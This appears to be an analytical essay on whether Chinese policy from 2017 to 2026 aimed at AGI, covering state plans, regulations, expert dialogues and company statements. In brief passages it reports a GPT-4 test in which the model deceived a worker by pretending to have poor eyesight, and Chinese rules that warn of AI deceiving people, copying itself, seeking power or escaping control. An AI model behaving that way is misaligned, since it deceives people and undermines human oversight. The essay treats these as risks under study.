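AGI had more support as a goal among Chinese researchers than Tan and Zhou's caution might suggest. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), described work at about 30 Chinese organizations along three routes to AGI. The first was mainstream machine learning, which includes large language models. The second was brain-inspired AI, which copies the brain's structure or workings and might eventually simulate a whole brain. The third was brain-computer interfaces, which might combine human and machine abilities instead of replacing one with the other.

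Some companies on the first route announced plans for general AI before ChatGPT was released, so Chinese interest in AGI did not begin with it. In 2017 a national laboratory led by Baidu said it would build a research platform for general AI. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy presented a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and said it aimed to create the world's leading AGI model. Baidu and Alibaba were also promoting themselves to customers and officials, who had been hearing since 2017 that AI was a national priority.

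The size of the CSET list depends on a broad definition. Hannas and colleagues rejected the term "AGI" as too closely tied to human intelligence and looked instead for AI that could work on its own in new situations, whether or not it reached the human level. Under this definition, research counts as a route to general AI even if the scientists only want to treat paralysis or recognize speech. Hannas and colleagues argued that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 fits this wider sense better than the English one does. Hannas and Chang were less cautious in *The Diplomat*, where they treated the Chinese and English terms as names for the same goal.

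Hannas and colleagues also read a race argument into the 2017 plan that its drafters did not make. They took its "first-mover advantage" to imply an ever-widening gap between China and other countries, because AI might design better versions of itself. The plan never mentions AI improving itself, and readers who see the argument only in their study could easily mistake the American analysts' reasoning for Beijing's.

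### Zhu Songchun's institute

The strongest evidence of state support for AGI research before ChatGPT is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET reports that it began in 2020 with state backing and openly aims at AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had spent nearly two decades at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where American military research agencies funded some of his work.

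Zhu avoided the large language models of OpenAI and Google in favor of an approach he called "small data, big task" (小数据、大任务). He illustrated it with two birds in a long essay published in Chinese in 2017, while he was still at UCLA. A parrot repeats phrases it has heard many times without understanding them, much as a neural network learns one narrow task from millions of examples. A city crow can learn from a few observations to drop nuts where cars will crush them and to collect the pieces when the traffic stops. Zhu wanted machines to learn like the crow and to understand causes, physical objects and people's intentions well enough to handle unfamiliar tasks.

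Beijing's support for this programme nearly passes the test of effect for AGI as a goal. Research on common sense in machines had no quick industrial use, and a government interested only in factory output or facial recognition would have had better things to fund. But Chinese governments had been recruiting eminent scientists from abroad for years, and the city may have funded the programme as much to attract Zhu as to pursue AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also had state support, was meanwhile building large language models, so officials had evidently not chosen a single route.

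Staff who had trained abroad brought the programme's science to China. Zhu earned his doctorate at Harvard under the mathematician David Mumford and developed his approach in American laboratories, with American colleagues. CSET counted some 30 top scientists at the institute who had studied at leading American and British universities, several of them under US government programmes. But they did not bring Silicon Valley's theory of AGI with them. Zhu's ideas came from computer vision and cognitive science, where few people talked about an intelligence explosion.

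Zhu drew his political argument from Chinese history. CSET reports that he told high-level state bodies that AGI was as important as "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite between 1964 and 1970. He made the comparison most prominently in March 2023, to the national political advisory body of which he is a member. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and had made officials much more willing to listen. Deng Zhidong had already cited the same programme in 2016 to ask for investment in what he called weak AI.

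Chinese scientists have good reasons to cite this example when they seek funding. Officials know it as proof that the state can succeed in a difficult technology if it concentrates people and money on it. The example also suits scientists returning from America, because most of the programme's celebrated leaders had studied abroad. The best known, the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, had worked at the California Institute of Technology.

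Americans who want a national AGI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. China became the fifth country to test an atomic bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States. The test was still a triumph for Beijing, because nobody could now threaten China with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation. A leader who took Zhu's comparison literally would conclude that China must have AGI, but need not believe that the first country to build it would dominate the rest.

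## 2023 to 2024: ChatGPT, the Politburo's call for general AI and the first safety rules

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo used the term "general AI" in a readout for the first time. It told officials to attach importance to developing general AI, foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) translated this as "artificial general intelligence", although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

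This was a regular meeting about the economy, though some later accounts call it a study session on AI. Jiang and Feng, who covered it for the South China Morning Post, describe it as the Politburo's quarterly meeting on social and economic development. The Politburo held its first two study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Because the sentence on general AI came from a regular meeting, it had the authority of an agreed decision, but it was a small part of a readout mostly about weak demand, housing, local debt and jobs.

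Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the whole paragraph on technology. The Politburo's orders on general AI were less detailed than those on electric vehicles, for which it wanted charging stations, energy storage and better power grids. The term was also not new to Chinese officials. In 2019 the state prosecutors' newspaper published an article on the criminal liability of "AGI robots", and in 2021 Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park".

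### What prompted the sentence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2023 | Beijing's city government promises to support a rival to ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 11 April 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration publishes draft rules for generative AI |
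| 28 April 2023 | The Politburo calls for attention to general AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Western and Chinese experts sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |

ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the Politburo's call for general AI. TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023) reports that Beijing's economic bureau promised in February, ten weeks before the Politburo met, to help leading companies build a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT". CSIS summarizes a speech from that summer in which Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a new industrial revolution.

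GPT-4 may help explain why the leaders referred to "general AI" instead of large models. In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published a widely read paper on GPT-4 called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". If the phrase reached the Politburo this way, it came from the West, but in connection with a commercial product that China lacked. The leaders could have wanted that product without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

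The pause letter is a less likely source, because the Politburo wanted more development. The letter could have inspired the clause on risk, but in the same readout the Politburo also told officials to prevent risks in property, local government debt and other areas. Chinese regulators were also already working on political risks from chatbots, and their draft rules of 11 April required AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". The statement on extinction could not have had any effect, because it came out a month later.

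Xi did address AI risk on 30 May, the day of that statement, when he chaired a meeting on national security. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China*, the meeting called for safeguarding political security and improving the "security governance" of internet data and AI. Heide seems to quote the same passage as a call for "a raised level of AI safety governance". The translations differ because *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". Heide's version sounds like a response to Western worries about AI, but the mention of political security and internet data suggests that Xi was thinking about threats to Party rule.

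Chinese investors also expected ordinary industrial policy. On the day of the Politburo meeting, the brokerage Zheshang Securities told clients that general AI meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. This is close to the strong sense of AGI, but the brokerage thought such machines were needed to connect factories and devices, and it recommended the smart car, home appliance, health care and elderly care sectors. A week later, the Party's top economic commission, also chaired by Xi, discussed "grasping the wave" of AI and other new technologies. China Banking News reports that the commission treated this as part of strengthening the real economy, meaning industry and services rather than finance.

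### Beijing's measures

Beijing's city government issued one document setting out 21 measures to promote general AI and another creating a partnership programme for companies. Heide treats both as carrying out the Politburo's instruction, but the city had probably started earlier. The 21 measures implement a broader plan to make Beijing a world centre of AI innovation. A draft of that plan, the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, dates from April 2023. Only two days of April remained after the Politburo met, so officials had almost certainly begun drafting the plan before the meeting.

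The draft forecasts that an "early form" (雏形) of general AI would appear by 2025. The city probably meant improved large models, since the same paragraph sets goals for models that handle language and images. If it meant human-level machines, it expected them sooner than most Western companies did. The city also wanted an AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025 and a much larger share of Chinese-made chips, because foreigners controlled some of the key technologies. These goals of industrial policy and self-reliance would have made sense without any belief in AGI.

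China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that the city announced the final plan and the 21 measures on 30 May. The Beijing Municipal Government's official English version of the measures (2023) calls the technology "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" and lists uses such as medical diagnosis, customer support for banks, self-driving cars and replies to residents' complaints. An English-speaking reader who took "AGI" literally would wrongly conclude that Beijing planned to use superhuman AI for these tasks.

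The measure on new research paths, such as embodied and brain-inspired AI, would have helped Zhu Songchun's institute, which the city already supported. The measure was therefore a continuation of an existing research programme as well as a response to ChatGPT.

Most of the practical help was for large models. Heide found that the city considered its need for computing power "urgent" and wanted to draw on neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It arranged for Alibaba's cloud company and a local supercomputing centre to supply processors, and for nine organizations to supply data. South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models* reported 39 partners in the programme, which aimed for more than ten commercial applications of large language models a year.

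Heide concludes that China had moved towards the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. This is right about large models, and the Western example did influence that move. But the city had adopted the companies' methods without showing that it shared their reasons for using them.

In the municipal documents, the city also called for more work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), a phrase from Western AI safety research that means making models do what people intend. OpenAI considered such work essential to controlling future superhuman systems, but it also makes ordinary chatbots follow instructions and avoid forbidden subjects. In the same part of the documents, the city required security assessments for models with "social mobilization capabilities", a category from China's 2018 internet rules for online services that could influence public opinion or help people organize.

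Other local governments followed. ChinaTalk mentions plans for general AI in Anhui and Guangdong provinces, some of which included brain-inspired AI and systems that reason about causes as well as language models. The applications were again mostly in health care, government services, city management and driving. In 2024 Beijing presented its next plan, Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), partly as a way of carrying out the general AI measures. Within a year or so, the city had turned a call for general AI into a plan for using AI in robots, schools, hospitals, the power grid, Party propaganda and censorship.

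### The industry ministry's contest

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) responded with a contest. Its *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), a notice dated 28 August 2023, invited companies and research institutes to take on tasks in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. It listed 12 tasks for general AI and 19 for humanoid robots. The ministry told those nominating projects to favour ones with good commercial prospects.

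The notice names no sum of money, although ChinaTalk describes the contest as a funding round. The ministry planned to shortlist up to five entrants for each topic, give them up to two years and then have outside experts choose no more than three winners. It asked the local governments and state companies that nominated entrants to provide more support, including money. The contest therefore shows what work on general AI the ministry considered useful, but not how much the central government was willing to spend on it.

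The ministry wanted clusters of at least 1,024 processors by 2025, with a combined speed above 500 petaflops, or 500 quadrillion calculations a second. Meta's research cluster, finished in 2023, had 16,000 Nvidia processors and a speed of nearly 5,000 petaflops, about ten times the Chinese minimum. It is a fairer comparison than the American clusters of 100,000 processors that ChinaTalk's skeptic uses, because those did not exist in 2023.

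A cluster that just met the target for 2025 could have performed an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁴ calculations in three months, running at 40% of its top speed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used more than ten times as many, about 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4. The cluster would thus have struggled to reproduce GPT-4, which OpenAI had released before the ministry announced its contest.

This makes it unlikely that the ministry was trying to win an AGI race with these projects, but it is weaker evidence about what officials believed. The target was only a minimum. The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and the ministry wanted clusters that would work with Chinese hardware and software. Officials who expected AGI soon might still have started with a small cluster if they could not buy the parts for a large one.

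The contest's other tasks suggest a more ordinary purpose. The ministry's list covers chips, training data, models for text, speech and images, and uses in manufacturing, public services, science and cybersecurity. Language models were supposed to reach a world-leading standard in Chinese and English and be used in cars, robots or voice assistants. The task on risk covers poisoned training data, software flaws and harmful content, but not the danger of people losing control of general AI.

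Ren Aiguang, an official in the ministry's science department, explained the purpose that September. According to *加大未来产业建设力度 数据将成关键生产要素与核心资源* (Guo, 2023), Ren called future industries a new engine for economic growth, with manufacturing as the main field, and said there was no time to lose in seizing an advantage in them. Ren applied this language of competition between countries equally to the metaverse.

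### Chinese signatories and expert dialogues

While ministries planned applications, several prominent Chinese scientists joined Western colleagues in warning about AI. Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter in March 2023. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, who had drafted the Beijing AI Principles, signed the statement on extinction in May.

Huang's later comments suggest that he had not become an opponent of AGI. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he came to argue that people should improve safety without slowing AI down. In 2025 he claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of the pause letter. This is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models since the letter.

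Other Chinese scientists spoke of losing control of AI but meant more ordinary problems. At a conference in 2022, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably and that people use them for fraud. Zhang knew of the Western argument about superhuman machines, but he thought the immediate problem was unreliable software.

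The warnings became more specific at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice in September 2024. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Zhang Ya-Qin; and Zhang Hongjiang, who had chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Western signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

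According to Wasil and Durgin, the scientists called on companies after the Oxford meeting to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to set "red lines". Developers would have to shut down every copy of an AI system that crossed one. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists warned that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and compared the cooperation they wanted with the efforts that had prevented nuclear war.

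The statements match Western writing because Western scientists helped write them. They show that senior Chinese scientists publicly accepted these ideas, but not that any of them would have expressed them this way on their own. The Chinese signatories also had reasons besides fear of AGI to take part. The meetings kept them in contact with the leading researchers in their field while the United States was cutting China off from advanced chips.

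Some of the signatories were close to government. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua who signed the Venice statement, chaired the expert committee that had written China's national AI principles in 2019. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Venice signatories wanted governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Three months after the statement, the standards committee TC260 published a draft guide to emergencies caused by generative AI.

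The Venice dialogue may have influenced that guide, but China already had a model for it in its Emergency Response Law, under which officials divide every emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260 applied the same four stages to AI. The incidents in the guide include cyberattacks and tampering with models, which any cybersecurity committee would cover without the dialogue's advice.

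### Comparing Chinese and American statements

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements on extreme AI risks from China and the United States to see whether experts in the two countries described the dangers in similar ways. For China, they preferred statements from officials, senior professors and people likely to advise policymakers. They chose the American statements in a similar way but concentrated on politicians and testimony to Congress.

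They concluded that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. They also found that only the Chinese material included rules against content that offends socialist values, and only the American material referred to a government AI safety institute, which China did not yet have.

The 12 excerpts that the paper prints as Chinese statements come from only seven sources. Three are from one TC260 standard, and two of those concern censorship. Four are from one government text on international cooperation. Only four of the 12 clearly concern AI turning against people or escaping their control, and three of those are by academics. One of the three is the warning about an intelligence explosion that Liu and colleagues almost certainly took from Bostrom, so the agreement between the two countries' experts is less independent than it seems.

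Wasil and Durgin kept only statements that acknowledged such threats, so they could not find the Chinese experts who dismiss them. They say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely the dangers are and had no access to private discussions. Most of the American statements come from politicians or people addressing them, while most of the individual Chinese statements come from professors. The study therefore cannot show whether Chinese leaders were as worried as American senators.

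### Xi's governance initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment. It calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. Chinese officials had used the same words in ethical norms issued in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Those norms also gave people the right to stop an AI system at any moment. The wording may remind Western readers of Bostrom or Russell, and if Western ideas about control did influence the initiative, they had probably entered Chinese policy by 2021.

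The initiative's proposal to test AI systems according to their level of risk resembles the European Union's AI Act more than it resembles anything written about AGI. It also has a Chinese precedent in the Data Security Law of 2021, which sorts data into categories and levels. The initiative's phrase "agile governance" had already appeared in the 2019 principles.

Much of the text is about who may have AI. Wasil and Durgin quote passages supporting open-source technology, equal access for all countries and an AI institution under the United Nations. These proposals suited a government that had lost access to American chips and wanted support from developing countries. The day before Xi's announcement, the United States tightened its restrictions on those chips. Xi must have approved the initiative before then, but earlier restrictions had already given him the same motive.

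Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had praised ChatGPT that summer, led the Chinese delegation. By signing, China formally agreed with the other governments that frontier AI might cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is nearly how Western researchers word the concern.

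China's signature on the declaration is stronger evidence than a professor's, but Britain was the host and had drafted the text. China may have signed mainly to secure a place in international talks from which some Western politicians wanted to exclude it. The declaration also imposed no obligations.

### Rules for generative AI

China's first binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company must register its model and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The company must show that the model upholds socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable.

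The scope of these rules is the best evidence of what regulators feared. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and exempt companies that develop models without releasing them to the public there. If regulators had worried that a powerful model might escape its developers' control, they would have needed to supervise training and internal use too. A censor has much less reason to do so, because the public doesn't see what an unreleased chatbot writes.

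The rules slowed Chinese companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. The delay shows that the government would accept slower releases to control content. ChinaTalk's skeptic cites it as proof that China was not racing, but the delay affected the release of chatbots rather than research, so Chinese companies could have kept working towards AGI while they waited.

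In early 2024 TC260 published its security requirements for generative AI, which warned of possible "long-term risks" from models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. This wording probably has a Western source. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In one test, GPT-4 persuaded a worker to solve an online puzzle for it by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight.

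The expert dialogue in Beijing proposed red lines on self-copying, self-improvement and deception, among other abilities. TC260 had published the requirements about ten days earlier, so the committee did not copy the scientists' statement. Both groups were probably using ideas that had become common among AI safety researchers in the previous year.

Chinese regulators' wish to control content explains this warning less well than it explains the rest of the document. Censors have some reason to fear a model that deceives its testers or changes itself after passing an assessment. But the regulators' earlier rules on algorithms and deepfakes did not mention self-copying software, and ordinary chatbots could not copy themselves. This document has the clearest trace of Western thinking about loss of control among the Chinese documents of 2023 and early 2024.

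The warning had little practical force. TC260 set out detailed tests for forbidden content, but none for deception or self-copying. A recommended national standard followed in April 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups, none of which is loss of control: content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and unreliable services.

### The Third Plenum and the safety framework

In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets economic policy for several years. Its decision mentions AI safety in two places. A passage on managing the internet and public opinion calls for better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. A later passage on public safety calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan* and lists it with food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

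The second passage matters more for the spread of ideas about AGI risk because it suggests that the leadership had begun to see AI as a possible cause of accidents and disasters, as well as a source of unwelcome opinions. But the Central Committee mentioned neither AGI nor loss of control, and it could have wanted supervision because of faulty self-driving cars or AI-assisted cyberattacks alone. Some of the subjects listed alongside AI resemble those in the Western statement on extinction, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the Chinese list also includes food safety, which is not an extinction risk.

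The AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September. TC260 published it with the national computer emergency response team and presented it as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework is guidance that does not bind companies. It covers flawed models and data, cyberattacks, fraud, job losses and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The framework's list of risks includes, near the end, the fullest official Chinese description of loss of control up to that time. It says AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Apart from self-awareness, these are standard elements of the Western argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and power. In 2021, Liu and colleagues had added a similar worry about consciousness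 to Bostrom's argument, so the argument may have reached the framework partly through Chinese scientists.

No familiar domestic concern accounts well for this passage. The Party's wish to control information explains other parts of the framework, such as those on AI that spreads false news or traps users in "information cocoons", but it would not require a warning about machines seizing power. The framework lists this danger under ethics, as a future risk, and TC260 proposed no specific test for it. TC260 gave the subject more attention in its 2025 revision.

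Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before and after release, to have testers attack the models to find weaknesses, and to check the models' alignment. Western companies and China's Zhipu had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories went further, agreeing to define risks so serious that they would stop developing a model if they could not reduce them.

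## 2025 to 2026: whether Beijing joined a race to AGI

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones even though the company had far fewer chips. R1 convinced many Americans that China could compete for AGI, and analysts then began debating whether the Chinese government was trying to do so.

ChinaTalk largely sided with the skeptic in its debate between the believer and the skeptic. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. In September 2025, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke made the same case more firmly in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards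 AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In April 2026, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to strengthen many industries and were not aiming at AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation, by contrast, called AGI a top-priority project of the Party. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) saw DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that China and the United States were racing to build AGI. They wrote that China's national government shared this goal with its companies.

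Both sides accept that AI is a high priority in Beijing and that the state pays for some research on general AI. They disagree about what the leaders expect from it. The Jamestown Foundation describes frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two "inseparable pillars", so it does not count putting AI into factories as evidence against an AGI strategy. This is reasonable, since a country can do both. But if factory software and basic research both count as support for AGI, almost any AI policy would be evidence of an AGI strategy.

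### AI+ and the Wuhan projects

Both sides cite the AI+ policy that the State Council issued in August 2025. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, lists the policy's main targets: AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati thinks the targets are mainly guidance for officials and companies on where to direct their efforts.

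The Jamestown Foundation reads the same policy as making AGI a national goal. It points to passages on large models for science, "AI-native" companies and software agents in public administration. None of the passages it quotes contains the Chinese term for general AI, and Jamestown describes their contents as "AGI-adjacent" and "applied AGI". The policy's targets also measure how many people and companies use AI, so China could reach the 90% target with the models of 2025.

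The foundation's examples from the provinces are mixed evidence of a research ambition. In 2023 Anhui province and the China Computer Federation held a national contest for applications of general AI as a way to attract companies, with subsidies for some winners who moved to the province. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 is better evidence, because it divides general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired branches.

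The best evidence of state-backed AGI research comes from Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues describe an institute that Peking University opened there in 2022, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. Its staff are building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand for people. They want the AI to help run the city and learn from its activity, and they hope that repeating this cycle will turn the AI into AGI. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included simulations with many agents in its guide for AGI research.

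So the state does fund work that its own scientists call AGI. But the uses Zhu gives for the simulator include early warning, monitoring the movement of people and managing very large cities. These would be useful to a government that wanted to keep order even if AGI never arrived. The computing power was also modest. In September 2024 the Wuhan centre that hosts the city's best-known large model had a capacity of 400 petaflops, less than the industry ministry had required of a single cluster in its 2023 contest.

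Hannas and colleagues infer a race mainly from organizations in both countries having the same goal. A shared goal is not enough evidence of a race, because two countries can both look for a cure for cancer without either fearing ruin if the other finds it first.

### The money

In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years. At the launch, its chairman, Ge Haijiao, said large models were shaping the global political and economic order and called them a pillar of national security. Officials from the main economic and science ministries attended, as did the head of Zhipu, a company that openly aims to build AGI. ChinaTalk's believer considers this proof of commitment.

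The table compares the programme with other spending, using figures from ChinaTalk and, for the four American companies, from Chan.

| Spender | Plan | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the whole AI industry | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure | $17 billion |
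| Stargate, a data-centre project by OpenAI and its partners | Intended spending | $100 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Planned investment in 2026 | $650 billion |

These sums are not strictly comparable. The American companies' investment includes ordinary cloud computing, and the Bank of China offers loans, shares, bonds, leasing and insurance instead of grants. The bank's money is for robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as AI models. State banks tend to avoid speculative projects, as the skeptic points out, and would be an odd choice to finance a gamble on AGI.

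Those who think Beijing joined the race argue that China would build larger clusters if it could buy the chips. Skeptics answer that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres, where they often sat idle. The skeptics have the better argument about intent, at least for 2024 and early 2025, because leaders who thought they were in a race could have ordered the chips concentrated in a few large centres, as China's leaders did with scarce resources for the atomic bomb in the 1960s.

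### What the leaders said and whom they met

The best quotation to support the view that Beijing joined a race to AGI is Gao Wen's "strategic commanding height", from the February 2025 *People's Daily* article. But a signed article does not commit the leadership, and the metaphor is a poor fit for a race that one side wins for good. High ground gives an army an advantage, but the army can lose it and take it back.

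Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, has far more authority. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as an attempt to calm the Americans. That is possible, and Ding ruled out only unrestrained competition, but his statement is still weak evidence against a race.

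The leaders' interest in DeepSeek is also hard to interpret. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a symposium on government policy, where he joined academics, officials and heads of state companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In February Liang attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping. The best seats went to makers of hardware, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the car company BYD. State television showed Liang briefly, but the official readout did not quote him, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

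If Liang urged Li to pursue AGI, it had no visible effect on the premier's annual work report that March, which promoted AI+, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. But nobody outside the room knows what Liang asked for, and the meetings may have been meant more to reassure private companies after several years of harsh regulation.

### The half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan

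The strongest evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI came in March 2026, when China's legislature approved a Five-Year Plan that calls for exploring paths to general AI. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. The term had reached the highest level of planning, probably in something close to its strong sense.

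The rest of the plan suggests that the drafters gave general AI less weight than applications. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, they follow the clause on general AI with a call for "high-value application scenarios" to drive improvements in models. A chapter and a long box then cover AI+, from crop breeding and power grids to teaching assistants and elderly care. The plan gives general AI no date, budget or responsible ministry.

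Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the plan, noted that the government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. She inferred that officials saw it as worth exploring over five years but not urgent enough for a one-year programme. The plan's box on frontier science contains a firmer promise, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", although Costigan thought the clause was the closest the plan came to mentioning AGI. The promise comes last in a paragraph on brain research, after new treatments for brain diseases. Chinese scientists had favoured this brain-inspired approach for years, and it draws little on the large language models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

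The plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are relevant to AGI because China would need them to train models as large as the American ones. However, China would also need a great deal of computing power to run ordinary AI services for 1.4 billion people. A study commits the government to very little, but if the clusters were built, skeptics who doubt that Beijing joined a race to AGI would lose one of their best arguments from early 2025.

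Nothing in the economic forecasts suggests that planners expected AGI soon. Concordia AI reports that the head of the planning agency expected AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. The State Council had set the same figure for related industries in 2017, before ChatGPT existed. The planners also counted on AI to create jobs, while preparing to monitor losses and retrain workers. They would hardly have hoped for a net benefit to employment if they had expected machines to match people at most cognitive tasks by 2030.

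Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the forum, found the plan similar in tone to the American government's AI Action Plan. He cites military metaphors and a phrase about winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". That phrase comes from the opening chapter and concerns the whole economy. In the chapter on AI+, the drafters wanted to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", so the competition there is over how AI is used in industry.

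Analysts disagree on how often the plan mentions AI. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, against six in the previous plan, while Concordia AI counted 30. Neither explains the method, but a count that left out the plan's boxes, or treated several mentions in one passage as one, could easily come to about 30. In the English translation, the part on digital technology mentions AI 46 times, and 21 of these are in the box on AI+. Translation can also raise the count, because English versions often insert "AI" where the Chinese has a word such as "agent". By either count, the plan gave AI far more attention than its 2021 predecessor did, and general AI was a tiny part of that.

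### What Chinese companies want

Qian argues in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that AGI is often just a business buzzword in China. One example is a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, with the joke that it is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify whose AGI they mean.

Several founders do seem to mean human-level AI by AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax comparing the road to it with the Communists' Long March. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, reasoned that wages make up half of global economic output, so a machine able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. He later named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Others disagreed, including Robin Li of Baidu, who said that the best models were far from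 AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

Founders have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Liang's case is more convincing because he had paid for DeepSeek from his own hedge fund and had little need to impress anyone. In July 2026, a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting in May between Liang and investors appeared on the Chinese internet. TechNode (2026) reports that, in the transcript, Liang put AGI research ahead of consumer products and revenue, and treated products as by-products of the research. The Low Down, a newsletter that published extracts, lists a technical route to AGI and the shortage of computing power among the subjects discussed.

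Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg could not verify the document. But Liang soon paused a further round of fundraising, partly out of frustration with the online reports, which suggests that at least some of the document was genuine. Separate evidence of Liang's commitment to AGI came in June, before the transcript appeared, when a source told the South China Morning Post that he had repeatedly assured investors of it.

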